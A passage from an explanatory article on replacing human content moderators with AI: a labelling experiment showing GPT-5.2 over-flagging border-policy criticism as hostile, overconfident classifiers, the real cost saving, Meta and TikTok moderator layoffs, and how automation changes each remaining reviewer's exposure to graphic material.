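Some of the AI's errors were systematic. GPT-5.2 found hostility in comments about border control more often than people did, by 49 percentage points, and every other version the team tried did much the same. Words about borders together with a negative tone seem to have been enough for a comment to be labeled hostile, whatever the writer's position. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores, but a platform that used the labels could end up suppressing ordinary criticism of border policy.

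Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Many moderation systems send only uncertain cases to people, so a confident mistake would never reach anyone who could correct it.

The saving in human reading was smaller than the prices suggest. The 1,200 comments that the researchers set aside for checking and testing needed several readers each, for a total of 4,350 judgements, while the 3,800 human training labels needed only one each. Replacing the training labels would therefore have saved less than half of the reading. The $316 is also an average per comment. The average per judgement is about $194, which makes the AI about seven times cheaper instead of eleven. The saving would grow with a bigger project,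 though, because a test set doesn't have to grow with the training data.

The result covers one kind of hostility in one language, and all six annotators lived in Germany. It is good evidence that people no longer need to write most of the training labels for a task like this. It doesn't show that AI can decide which labels are right, because the researchers used human judgements for that.

### What automation has done to moderators

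Social media companies have gone further than AI developers in replacing reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta's widely repeated target of 90% applies only to certain kinds of content, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

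TikTok announced hundreds of layoffs among its London moderators in August 2025, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes further cuts in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the company planned to cut about 300 jobs there, net of 320 new posts. It announced another round of cuts in Dublin a few weeks later.

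Not all of these jobs went to machines. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after Meta ended a contract. Meta said at the time that it had moved the work elsewhere and wasn't reducing its reviewing, according to the Reuters story *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. TikTok's email to its British staff mentioned both "advanced technology" and its outside partners. One worker told Novara Media for *Inside TikTok’s Mass Sacking* that the company really wanted "a cheaper market with cheaper people". Automation can reduce the number of people who see the material, while outsourcing only shifts it to other people, who often have lower pay and less support.

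Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the AI does the job. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that, according to Meta, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Both could be right, because an average over all posts can hide poor results in smaller languages. The Guardian report, which Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, also says that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, which would make mistakes harder to correct.

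These systems depend on human moderators having already viewed harmful material. Meta now uses its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). The union Verdi said that TikTok's moderators in Berlin, who went on strike in 2025, had trained the AI that was to replace them (quoted in heise online's *Berlin*). Jacobin's *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025) adds that TikTok hadn't told them this was the purpose. The commentator Charles Arthur, quoted by Heer, describes AI moderation as "traumatising nobody". That may become true of future reviewing, but it overlooks the people whose decisions the AI learned from. Many of them have now lost their jobs, and some of the Berlin moderators could also lose their right to live in Germany.

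### Are the cases left to people the hardest?

A common worry is that automation takes the easy cases and leaves people with the worst. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) partly confirms this, saying that people will handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions". Qian's team noted a similar trend in data labelling.

But cases that are hard to judge are not always disturbing. A sarcastic comment about immigration, for example, is difficult to classify but unlikely to traumatize a reviewer. A video of a beheading is a good candidate for automation because it is horrible to watch and easy to classify. If AI takes over the repetitive graphic material, as Meta intends, the remaining work could become more demanding and less traumatic.

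The division may not be so neat. Meta also has people handle reports to law enforcement, which can involve some of the worst material on its platforms. TikTok says automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026, but the rest could still number more than five million. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people catch what the software misses, and she remembers seeing material that included rape, terrorism and child abuse. Confident errors like those in Hakimi's experiment are a different problem, because they keep some hard cases from ever reaching a person.

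How much graphic material each moderator sees depends on which posts the AI handles. Suppose 100 moderators each review 400 posts a day, and 5% of the posts are graphic, so each person sees 20 graphic posts. AI then handles 90% of all posts but only half of the graphic ones, and the company keeps ten moderators. Together they see half as much graphic material as the original team did, but each of them now sees 100 graphic posts a day. If the AI instead handles 95% of the graphic posts, each moderator sees ten. The company could accurately describe either outcome as a 90% cut in human review. Meta's announcements don't give the amount of graphic material each remaining reviewer sees in a day, which is needed to distinguish the two.
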